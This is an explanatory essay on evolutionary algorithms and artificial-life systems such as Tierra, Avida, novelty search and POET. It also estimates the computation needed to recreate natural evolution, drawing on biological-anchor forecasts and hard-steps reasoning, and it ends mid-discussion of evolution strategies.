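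The best program contained several techniques that researchers already knew. It added noise to its inputs, kept its corrections to the weights at a standard size, and combined weights from different stages of training. Other runs adapted to their conditions. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved programs that made smaller corrections as training went on, compared with only 3 of 30 when there was more time.

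After the search, people also had to tune the evolved program's constants, remove useless instructions and test which of the others mattered. The programs had no loops or reusable functions, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately. It could not discover convolution, because no combination of the available operations could express it.

The program that rediscovered backpropagation has only 14 instructions. Someone who knows the method could write them in a few minutes, so it fails Yampolskiy's test. But people took decades to develop backpropagation and learn to use it well. His test measures how long a program takes to write, which can be a poor guide to how hard it was to think of.

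## Can artificial evolution be made to keep inventing?

Koza and his successors evolved programs towards targets that people had chosen, so a search was finished once it reached its target. Natural selection has no target and has kept producing new forms of life. Trees, for example, created habitats for vines, which in turn created habitats for insects. Researchers call a process open-ended if it can go on producing new and more complex things without a fixed end point. They have been trying to build one on a computer since about 1990, but their runs usually produce new things at first and then level off.

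### Artificial worlds that levelled off

The ecologist Tom Ray built one of the first such worlds, Tierra. He wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Tierra had no fitness function. Mutations came from copying errors, and programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. These programs had lost their copying instructions, which made them shorter and quicker to copy, and they ran a neighbour's instead. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also mentions symbiosis among Tierra's programs. Ray had not specified any of these behaviours, but the programs only found new ways to copy themselves or to exploit each other's copying. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues call the results "limited but interesting".

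In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the circuits that controlled them. He ran separate searches for swimming, walking, jumping and following a light. Some of the swimmers wriggled like snakes and others paddled, though a few creatures exploited flaws in the simulated physics. But a search that rewards swimming speed favors only changes that make a creature swim faster.

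Sims also made creatures compete for a cube, so each improvement by one side gave the other a new problem to solve. Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that competition alone is not enough because the world around the competitors stays the same. Programs that play against themselves have become superb at Go, but playing more Go will not teach them to drive or write poetry.

Avida's developers added rewards. The physicist Chris Adami, who started the project after learning about Tierra, told O'Neill that the rewards were the most important difference between the two systems (*Digital Evolution*, 2003). *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) explains that an Avida organism reads strings of 32 bits, manipulates them and outputs the result. If the output is the correct answer to a logic function, the organism can get extra processor time, which lets it copy itself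 sooner.

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to test how a complicated ability evolves. They rewarded nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit. The organisms had only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives a 0 where both bits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs. One way to do it, with *A* = 0011 and *B* = 0101, is:

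| Step | Result | Rewarded function | Multiplies processor time by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* = *A* NAND *B* | 1110 | NAND | 2 |
| *Q* = *A* NAND *P* | 1101 | OR_N | 4 |
| *R* = *B* NAND *P* | 1011 | OR_N again | no second reward |
| *S* = *Q* NAND *R* | 0110 | XOR | 16 |
| *S* NAND *S* | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

An organism that outputs these intermediate results can therefore earn rewards on the way to EQU. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward:

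| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested about 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length, so the search had little chance of success without intermediate rewards.

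The successful lineages did not improve at every step. In the lineage Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step. The mutation just before it had destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A hill-climbing algorithm that rejected every harmful change would have discarded the organism with that mutation.

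Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This defends Darwin well, but people chose the nine functions and set their rewards, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to keep inventing. By step 306 the lineage could perform all nine, and after that it could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. For almost a decade, every organism in Avida also lived in the same niche, until its developers added different resources for populations to adapt to.

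### How to tell whether novelty continues

To measure novelty, researchers have to decide what to count. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated society of language-model agents, points out that most definitions of open-endedness require them to decide this in advance, although an open-ended process should produce things nobody anticipated.

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their colleagues counted new components, such as genes or species, that lasted longer than chance would explain. For an artificial system, they could estimate the effect of chance by running a second copy with random selection. By their measures, evolutionary activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they compared with it.

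Another approach is to measure complexity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use a measure that they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = (bits per byte judging only by how often each byte occurs) − (bits per byte after compression)

Random bytes score about 8 − 8 = 0, because they do not compress. If a single program of 64 different bytes fills the memory with copies of itself, the score is close to 6 − 0 = 6. The measure is good at detecting when a self-copying program takes over, but it can never exceed 8. A run could therefore keep producing inventions forever after its score stopped rising.

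### Rewarding difference instead of progress

An ambitious target can be a poor guide for a search. Clune borrows an example from Joel Lehman and NEAT's co-designer Kenneth Stanley, in which someone tries to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that score highest on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, as nearly every string does in the needle-in-a-haystack problem. A target can also be deceptive, like the trap function.

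Lehman and Stanley's remedy was novelty search, which ignores the target and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tested it by evolving networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. Novelty search scored each robot by its distance from where others had finished:

novelty = average distance from the robot's end point to the *k* nearest end points of other robots

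If *k* is 2, a robot that finishes 1 and 2 metres from its two nearest neighbours scores 1.5, while one that finishes 6 and 8 metres from its own scores 7. The second robot leaves more offspring even if it is further from the exit.

In the harder of two mazes, the ordinary search reached the exit in only 3 of 40 runs, because dead ends near the exit scored well. Novelty search reached it in 39 of 40. Its robots soon finished in all the places that were easy to reach, so they had to steer around walls to reach new ones, including the exit.

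But the maze had a limited floor area, and the researchers had decided that only the end point mattered. If they had measured novelty by differences in the network's weights, the search could have kept collecting different networks that all drove into the first wall. Clune imagines rewarding robots for visiting new places in a simulated San Francisco, where they would have to learn to open doors, climb stairs and take lifts. But he doubts that rewarding novelty alone could reproduce what happened on Earth, because animals also compete with others that live in the same way.

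### Many niches and new problems

Quality-diversity algorithms combine both pressures. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides possible designs into niches and keeps the best candidate in each. For walking robots, the niches might be combinations of height and weight, and the best candidate the fastest robot. If a tall, thin robot produces a short, heavy mutant, the mutant competes with the fastest short, heavy robot found so far. Clune calls this goal switching and compares it to the invention of the microwave oven, which came from radar research rather than from attempts to build a better cooker.

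Clune and his colleagues used this method to build a robot that could adapt to substantial damage in one or two minutes. But a grid of ten heights by ten weights has only 100 niches. Once they are all full, the search can improve the robots but cannot create new niches.

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, also evolves the problems. In the original version, which Clune helped design, the problems are obstacle courses with hills, gaps and tree stumps, and the solvers are networks that control a walking robot.

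1. The computer trains a robot on an easy course.
2. When the robot does well enough, the computer copies the course and changes it slightly, for example by widening a gap.
3. It tests the existing robots on the new course, and discards the course if it is too easy or too hard.
4. The robot that did best moves a copy of its network to the new course and trains there, while training continues on the old one.

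Robots can also move between courses later, and a transferred robot sometimes does better than one that has stopped improving on its own course. POET's designers reported that robots could not solve many of the resulting courses when trained directly on them from the start. This is good evidence that a varied set of problems can lead a search to abilities it would otherwise miss.

But POET can only change the settings of its obstacle courses. Clune concedes that it can widen a gap but can't create a door, a lake or a game of chess.

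### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

POET was a small part of a larger plan. Clune argued in 2019 that most researchers were following a "manual" approach, in which people discover the parts of an intelligent machine one at a time and someone later combines them. He listed more than fifty possible parts, including memory, planning, curiosity and ways to avoid forgetting old skills, and thought the list might be missing many more. Fifty parts can interact in 1,225 pairs, and a part that works well with one set of partners may fail with another. The most ambitious projects he knew of had combined about six to thirteen parts.

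His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of the machine as possible. He called learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work", because natural selection had already produced human minds. The plan has three parts: learning the network's layout, learning the rule it learns by, and generating the environments it learns in. He did not want this called an evolutionary approach, since gradient descent could also run the outer search.

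Clune thought that his path would probably reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain, mainly because of the computation it would need. Natural evolution had needed an "unfathomable" amount, and he hoped that researchers could extract its principles "without requiring a planet-sized computer". He acknowledged that the manual approach used computation more efficiently and might produce general AI before enough computation was available for his own plan.

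Clune's first pillar, the automated search for architectures, has done worse than he expected. He thought searches like the one that designed AmoebaNet-A would replace human designers, but people designed the transformer, which language models still use. He had also allowed that the manual approach might need only a few parts instead of hundreds, and that now looks more likely.

The second pillar has partly succeeded, by an unexpected route. Clune described networks that learn a new task through changes in their internal activity while their weights stay fixed. Language models can do something similar when a user gives them a few examples of an unfamiliar task. They acquired this ability through gradient descent on text, without an evolutionary search or a special set of learning tasks. But their developers still choose the training rule, so learned rules have not replaced hand-designed ones.

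Clune considered generated environments the hardest pillar, and progress on them has been real but limited. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which trains an agent for two-player games. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. It then concentrates training on those combinations. As training went on, the laser tag levels gained more walls and the racing tracks gained more sharp turns. The levels became harder as the agent's skill grew, but MAESTRO did not invent new games.

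A freer generator, however, could produce endless trivial variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of two. OMNI, a 2023 system from Clune's group, therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. This avoids writing a formula for interestingness, but the judgements come from a model trained on human text. *TerraLingua* objects that such systems build an agenda into the search, and uses its own language-model judge only after a run has finished.

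### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written program that could copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could arise without a hand-written one to start from. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two random programs, ran them as one, and separated them again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner, but the computer did not score the results.

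In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that self-copying arose mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers weakens this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects a self-copying program as soon as it appears. It runs the program through five rounds of copying, with random bytes as its partner, and repeats this several times to check that most of the program survives. The researchers could then compare the paired programs with simple guessing:

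| Source of the programs | Average number tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Programs running in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

Running programs in pairs finds self-copying programs about six times as efficiently as blind guessing, but guessing becomes much better with a little human knowledge, such as the number 64. This is the length of a program, so the copying instruction can use it to locate the start of the partner program. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find self-copying programs, although the programs need it to spread.

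Whether a self-copying program arises by chance depends partly on how short it can be, because each additional byte that has to be exactly right makes this 256 times less likely. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest one Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language reduced this to 25. No self-copying program arose spontaneously in either language in billions of executions.

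Once programs can copy themselves, evolution can begin, but it may not produce much that is new. In one of the set-ups, later self-copying programs changed over time but remained "broadly similar" to earlier ones. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, which determines what each instruction does, stays fixed while the programs evolve.

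### A society of language models

In *TerraLingua*, each organism is an agent controlled by a language model. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they look for food, exchange messages and have offspring. They die when they run out of energy or after 100 time steps. They can also write documents, which other agents can read and revise even after the writer dies. The language model never changes, so these agents, unlike ones that rewrite their own code, can accumulate new abilities only through what they leave behind.

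The researchers ran each set of conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps. A separate language model then rated the novelty of every document and traced which earlier documents each one built on. The researchers assessed complexity by combining measures such as vocabulary, sentence structure and how well the text compressed.

| Condition | Average length of run, in steps | Documents per agent | Highly novel documents | Complexity score |
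|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Prompt that encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Documents that nobody can read | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

In the standard runs, the longest chains of documents averaged 175 steps. One chain began with notes about first meetings and led to proposals for working together, then to rules for sharing energy and a master plan that used other agents' maps of food. Such chains are better evidence of accumulation than the novelty scores, which depend on what earlier documents contained. A note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" got the maximum score of 5 because it was one of the first.

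But the agents' language model had already learned about plans and rules from human writing, so the agents did not have to invent them from nothing. The most complex documents came from agents prompted to be creative, and those populations died out after an average of 108 steps, barely more than one lifetime. Their high score probably reflects what the model could already write rather than growth in the culture's complexity.

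*TerraLingua* concludes that its world supports open-ended cultural evolution, and says that rising complexity should be part of the test for it. But its complexity scores average all the documents in a run, so they do not show whether later documents were more complex than earlier ones. A full 3,000-step run also covers only 30 lifetimes, which would be a short test even if complexity had risen throughout. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have demonstrated an artificial run in which complexity kept growing for as long as the run continued.

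## How much computation would it take to repeat natural evolution?

Natural selection has produced at least one species with general intelligence, which raises the question of whether a genetic algorithm could do the same on a fast enough computer. As early as 1976, Moravec cited evolution's success as a reason for optimism, comparing it to how birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people could fly. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce it too.

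Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two arguments here. One is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design, since a blind process managed it, so engineers will probably find some way. The other, which they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is about copying the process itself:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
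3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant work that natural selection did.
4. So, before long, genetic algorithms will be able to produce systems with human-level intelligence.

The first premise is well established. The second is less certain, because evolution might have succeeded on Earth through extraordinary luck. The third requires both fast hardware and a genetic algorithm that uses computation about as well as nature did. Evolution in artificial worlds such as Tierra and Avida levelled off, and a faster computer might only have made it level off sooner.

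### Counting the neurons

Scoring the candidates is usually the part of a genetic algorithm that takes the most computation. Scoring an animal's intelligence probably means simulating its brain, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, and got 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

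Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To fit a billion years into one year of running, the computer has to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than they run in nature:

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOP/s per neuron

The result depends on how much detail each neuron needs:

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed, in FLOP/s | Total over the year, in FLOP |
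|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated together | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Their inputs do give the high end, but they put the low end at about 10³⁴. A low end of 10³¹ would require each neuron to use only one operation every 17 minutes, so that figure is probably an error.

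The correction slightly strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach just under 10³¹ FLOP/s after a century and 10³⁴ FLOP/s after about 120 years.

The largest published estimates for training a language model are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although companies often keep the figure secret and some runs may be larger. Even the smallest figure in the table is 600 trillion times as much. Blackwell Ultra chips, which draw about 1,400 watts each, would use about 9 × 10²⁸ joules to do that much computation, more energy than Earth receives from the sun in 20,000 years.

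### Worms, DNA and sunlight

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate based on the number of worms. Cotra was estimating how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six anchors, the evolution anchor, is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons.

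Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*. She allowed each worm 10,000 FLOP/s and supposed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's estimate is within a factor of about three of the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, though this is partly a coincidence. Her worms have far fewer neurons than their insects, but she allowed about 33 FLOP/s per neuron instead of 1.

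Cotra used the anchor as a cautious upper estimate. She thought researchers could improve on evolution, and gave about a 10% chance that training would need more computation than the anchor suggests. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train. All the brains in her calculation together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

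Training a language model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes only as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution by Cotra's estimate, but it can produce a broadly capable system. This is strong evidence that general competence can be reached with much less computation than evolution used. But these models learned by gradient descent from human text, so they do not show that a genetic algorithm could need as little.

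Estimates based on DNA are much larger. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the total at 5.3 × 10³⁷ bases, the "letters" of the genetic code, give or take about two-thirds. Cells transcribe DNA into RNA when they use a gene, and Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* (2020) quotes a calculation that assumes a rate of 30 bases a second. If cells transcribed all their DNA at that rate, they would process about 1.6 × 10³⁹ bases a second, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁶ bases over three billion years.

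Copying DNA when cells divide is much rarer. If an average cell divided once every million seconds, or about 12 days, cells would have copied about 5 × 10⁴⁸ bases over the same period.

A third approach starts with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* describes an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil, who divided the energy that Earth receives from the sun by this limit and got about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. He then reduced the figure by a factor of about 10¹¹ because living things are warm and inefficient, use only a little of the sunlight, and need many erasures for each FLOP. That leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

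| Activity counted | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems, from worms | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Nervous systems, from insects | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |
| Life's use of sunlight | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| DNA bases copied | 5 × 10⁴⁸ bases |
| DNA bases transcribed | 1.5 × 10⁵⁶ bases |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different activities. Bacteria have no neurons, so they add nothing to the first two rows, but their DNA counts toward the last two. Transcription mostly serves to keep an organism alive, and a programmer who simulates only brains can leave it out. Copying DNA is closer to what a genetic algorithm does when it makes new candidates, but it leaves out the computation needed to test them. Copying a base also takes a different amount of work from a FLOP, so the rows are not directly comparable.

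Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Erdil's figure by assuming that life turns energy into computation as efficiently as a human body does. This gave them an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for all of life's computation. Cotra's estimate for nervous systems alone is higher, so either the bound is too low or the estimate is at least five times too high.

### What engineers could leave out

People who wanted to evolve intelligence on computers could skip some of what natural selection did. Computers run on electricity, so there would be no need to evolve a way for cells to use energy. They could also leave out the contest between parasites and immune systems, and stop testing mutations that have always proved fatal.

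Natural selection is also a noisy test of intelligence. A clever animal can die in a flood, and a bigger brain may not help enough to make up for the extra food it needs. If a mutation raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 51%, it takes about 20,000 animals with the mutation and 20,000 without it to distinguish the effect from chance with reasonable confidence. If an engineer could measure reasoning directly, and the same mutation raised the score by half a standard deviation, about 32 of each would be enough, or about 600 times fewer.

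Shulman and Bostrom expected large savings from such changes, but could not say whether they would be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". These possibilities have very different consequences, even starting from the cheapest estimate of 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP:

| Orders of magnitude saved | FLOP left | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10³⁶ | 6 billion of the largest training runs |
| 10 | 3 × 10³¹ | 60,000 of the largest training runs |
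| 25 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | Six seconds on one Blackwell Ultra chip |

The last row is implausible for any method people have tried. AutoML-Zero must have used far more than 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP just to find small programs that classify pictures. If engineers cut the computation by 10 orders of magnitude, the chips would use about as much electricity as the whole world uses in a month. To reduce the computation to the level of the largest training run, engineers would need to cut the lowest estimate by about 15 orders of magnitude, or the most detailed one by about 25.

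It is also hard to know what a simulation of evolution can safely leave out. In Avida, evolving the hardest logic function depended on rewards for simpler ones and, in one lineage, on a harmful mutation. Someone who had removed everything that didn't look like progress would have removed both. Contests with predators and rivals may matter to intelligence even if contests with parasites don't.

### The cost of a world

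Brains evolve in bodies that need surroundings, so a programmer repeating evolution would also need computation to simulate a physically realistic world, which nature already had. Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's estimate in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. Two of his examples were the computer game *Minecraft*, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere, which ran on a machine capable of about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

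Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these simulations throughout evolution would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, but each figure is for a single world, and one game of *Minecraft* is too small to hold 10²¹ worms. If simulating each worm's body and the soil around it took 10⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as simulating its nervous system, the total would rise to about 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

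More detail would cost far more. The post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neurons are only a small part of what evolution computed, and that a true upper bound would have to include molecules. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the calculation, its author allows one FLOP per second for each atom:

10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for everything else × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

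The factor of 10⁶ is a guess, and one FLOP per second is far too little to simulate an atom. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, which would add at least 15 orders of magnitude to the estimate.

Building robots would remove the need to simulate physics, but the robots would have to live and reproduce in real time. Shulman and Bostrom thought they might take millions of years to repeat the important developments. They also doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature, and suggested an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning. A reply to Sempere's post similarly suggests that evolution on a computer might consist of fairly simple games played for an enormously long time.

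Simulating every atom is probably unnecessary. But in the simple worlds researchers have built so far, evolution stopped producing much that was new. A richer world might keep evolution going, but it would take more computation to simulate. It may therefore not be possible to reduce computation both by simplifying the environment and by shortening the search.

### Did evolution just get lucky?

All these estimates assume the argument's second premise, that evolution would succeed again if someone repeated it. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, brains can improve step by step, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, it takes so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In either case, people on a successful planet would find that evolution had produced them. Because of this observation selection effect, they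 can't infer from their own existence how rare such planets are.

The effect does not apply to most of evolution's other products. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers. Finding it on Earth should make them 99% confident that the figure is 100%. Finding intelligence on Earth is not similar evidence that it evolves easily, because observers would find it on their own planet however rarely it evolved.

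Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as everyone in a civilisation. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to theories on which more observers like them exist. Suppose that there are a million planets with life, and that someone initially gives equal probability to two theories:

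| | Intelligence is easy (1 planet in 10) | Intelligence is hard (1 planet in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with civilisations | 100,000 | 10 |
| Share of civilisations that find evolution succeeded | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-indication | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Self-sampling leaves the probabilities unchanged because a random civilisation makes the same observation under both theories. Self-indication favours the easy theory by 10,000 to 1 because that theory predicts 10,000 times as many civilisations.

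The self-indication assumption would rescue the second premise, but it would do so almost regardless of what biologists discover. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if the odds are as extreme as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, evidence favouring the hard theory by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many people like them should become certain that they live in one. Some philosophers accept such results, but the results are a good reason not to rest a forecast about computers on this assumption alone.

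### What octopuses and crows add

People who prefer self-sampling need evidence that the selection effect could not have produced. Clever animals in other lineages would count, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in the line leading to humans.

Getting from a simple nervous system to the intelligence needed to use tools was probably not a freak event, because tool use evolved separately in several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can make tools too. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a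 tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

The common ancestor may still have been lucky. Eyes evolved in many lines of animals, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that an earlier ancestor already had. The first nervous system could have had some equally useful feature that nobody has recognised. Crows, elephants and humans may also have shared some later luck if the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed larger brains to evolve, though this is less likely to explain the octopus's intelligence.

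Crows fall short of human intelligence, and no other living species has reached it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from evolving comparable intelligence by taking over their habitats or killing them off, and all our closest human relatives are extinct.

### Picking locks in an hour

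Our late arrival in Earth's history also suggests that intelligence doesn't evolve very easily. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

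The economist Robin Hanson explains the reasoning with locks. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and only those who succeed report their times. One lock takes an hour on average, another 10 hours and another 100. Among those who succeed, all three locks take about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. The time left after the last lock opens is similar too.

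A hard step in evolution is one that would, on average, take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. If life has to pass *n* of these in order, the chance of finishing within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed before their time *T* runs out, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore

(*t* / *T*)ⁿ

Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period:

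| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. Shulman concludes that there were probably no more than seven, and that at most one has happened since the first primates. If there were seven and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the chance that another fell within the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is less than 1%.

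This is encouraging for engineers if the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, because a computer program doesn't need either. But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one is. A step that takes a trillion years on average would look much the same in the fossil record as one that takes ten billion. The model also assumes that a failed attempt at a step doesn't prevent later attempts. If the first kind of nervous system to evolve usually prevented better kinds from replacing it, evolution could get stuck on most planets, and the timing of events on Earth wouldn't show it.

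Repeating evolution would take more computation if success after the first nervous systems depended on luck. If only one run in a million succeeded, the lowest estimate would rise from 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil thought the correction for luck was probably no more than this factor of a million. The correction might be unnecessary if the important abilities appeared within the last 10 million years, since hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart.

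A programmer can also save a simulation and return to it later, which is impossible on a planet. Suppose success requires three lucky steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Starting over after every failure would take about a million attempts. Saving the population after each success and retrying only the next step would take about 300. But the programmer would have to recognise each success when it happened, even if the animals that had taken the step were not yet any cleverer than the rest.

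## Why did gradient descent produce broadly capable systems before evolution did?

Natural evolution needed so much computation partly because selection gets very little information from each life. An animal may live for years, but selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves. A genetic algorithm has the same weakness. If it checks only whether a child scored higher than its parent, it gets one bit of information, even if the child contains a billion numbers. Gradient descent uses each example to calculate how to change each of those numbers.

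### A direction for every weight

Gradient descent gets these directions by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error through the layers of a network. Suppose the delivery app estimates trip times with two weights, multiplying the distance by *w* and then the result by *v*. If *w* is 2 and *v* is 2.5, a 3-kilometre trip gives 2 × 3 = 6, then 2.5 × 6 = 15 minutes. The courier takes 21 minutes, so the squared error is (21 − 15)² = 36.

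| Slope of the squared error with respect to | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the prediction | 2 × (15 − 21) | −12 |
| *v* | −12 × 6 | −72 |
| the middle value | −12 × 2.5 | −30 |
| *w* | −30 × 3 | −90 |

The slopes for *v* and *w* are both negative, so raising either weight a little reduces the error. Each line of the calculation reuses an earlier result, so the computer doesn't have to start again for every weight. In a large network, working backwards takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Gradient descent therefore gets the slopes for all the weights with about as much computation as three forward runs. In a network with a billion weights, measuring the same slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a billion forward runs.

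Backpropagation works only if a small change to a weight causes a small, calculable change in the error. It can't improve the structure of Koza's program trees, because an operator such as a plus sign can't change by a small amount. Someone has to design a suitable network before gradient descent can start, whereas a genetic algorithm can also search over network designs and programs.

### Estimating the direction from scores

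An evolution strategy tries to recover a direction from scores alone. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, the computer makes *n* copies of a network and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. It scores the copies, then averages the noise, giving more weight to noise that scored well:

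estimated direction = (1 / (*n* × *σ*)) × sum over all copies of (score × noise)

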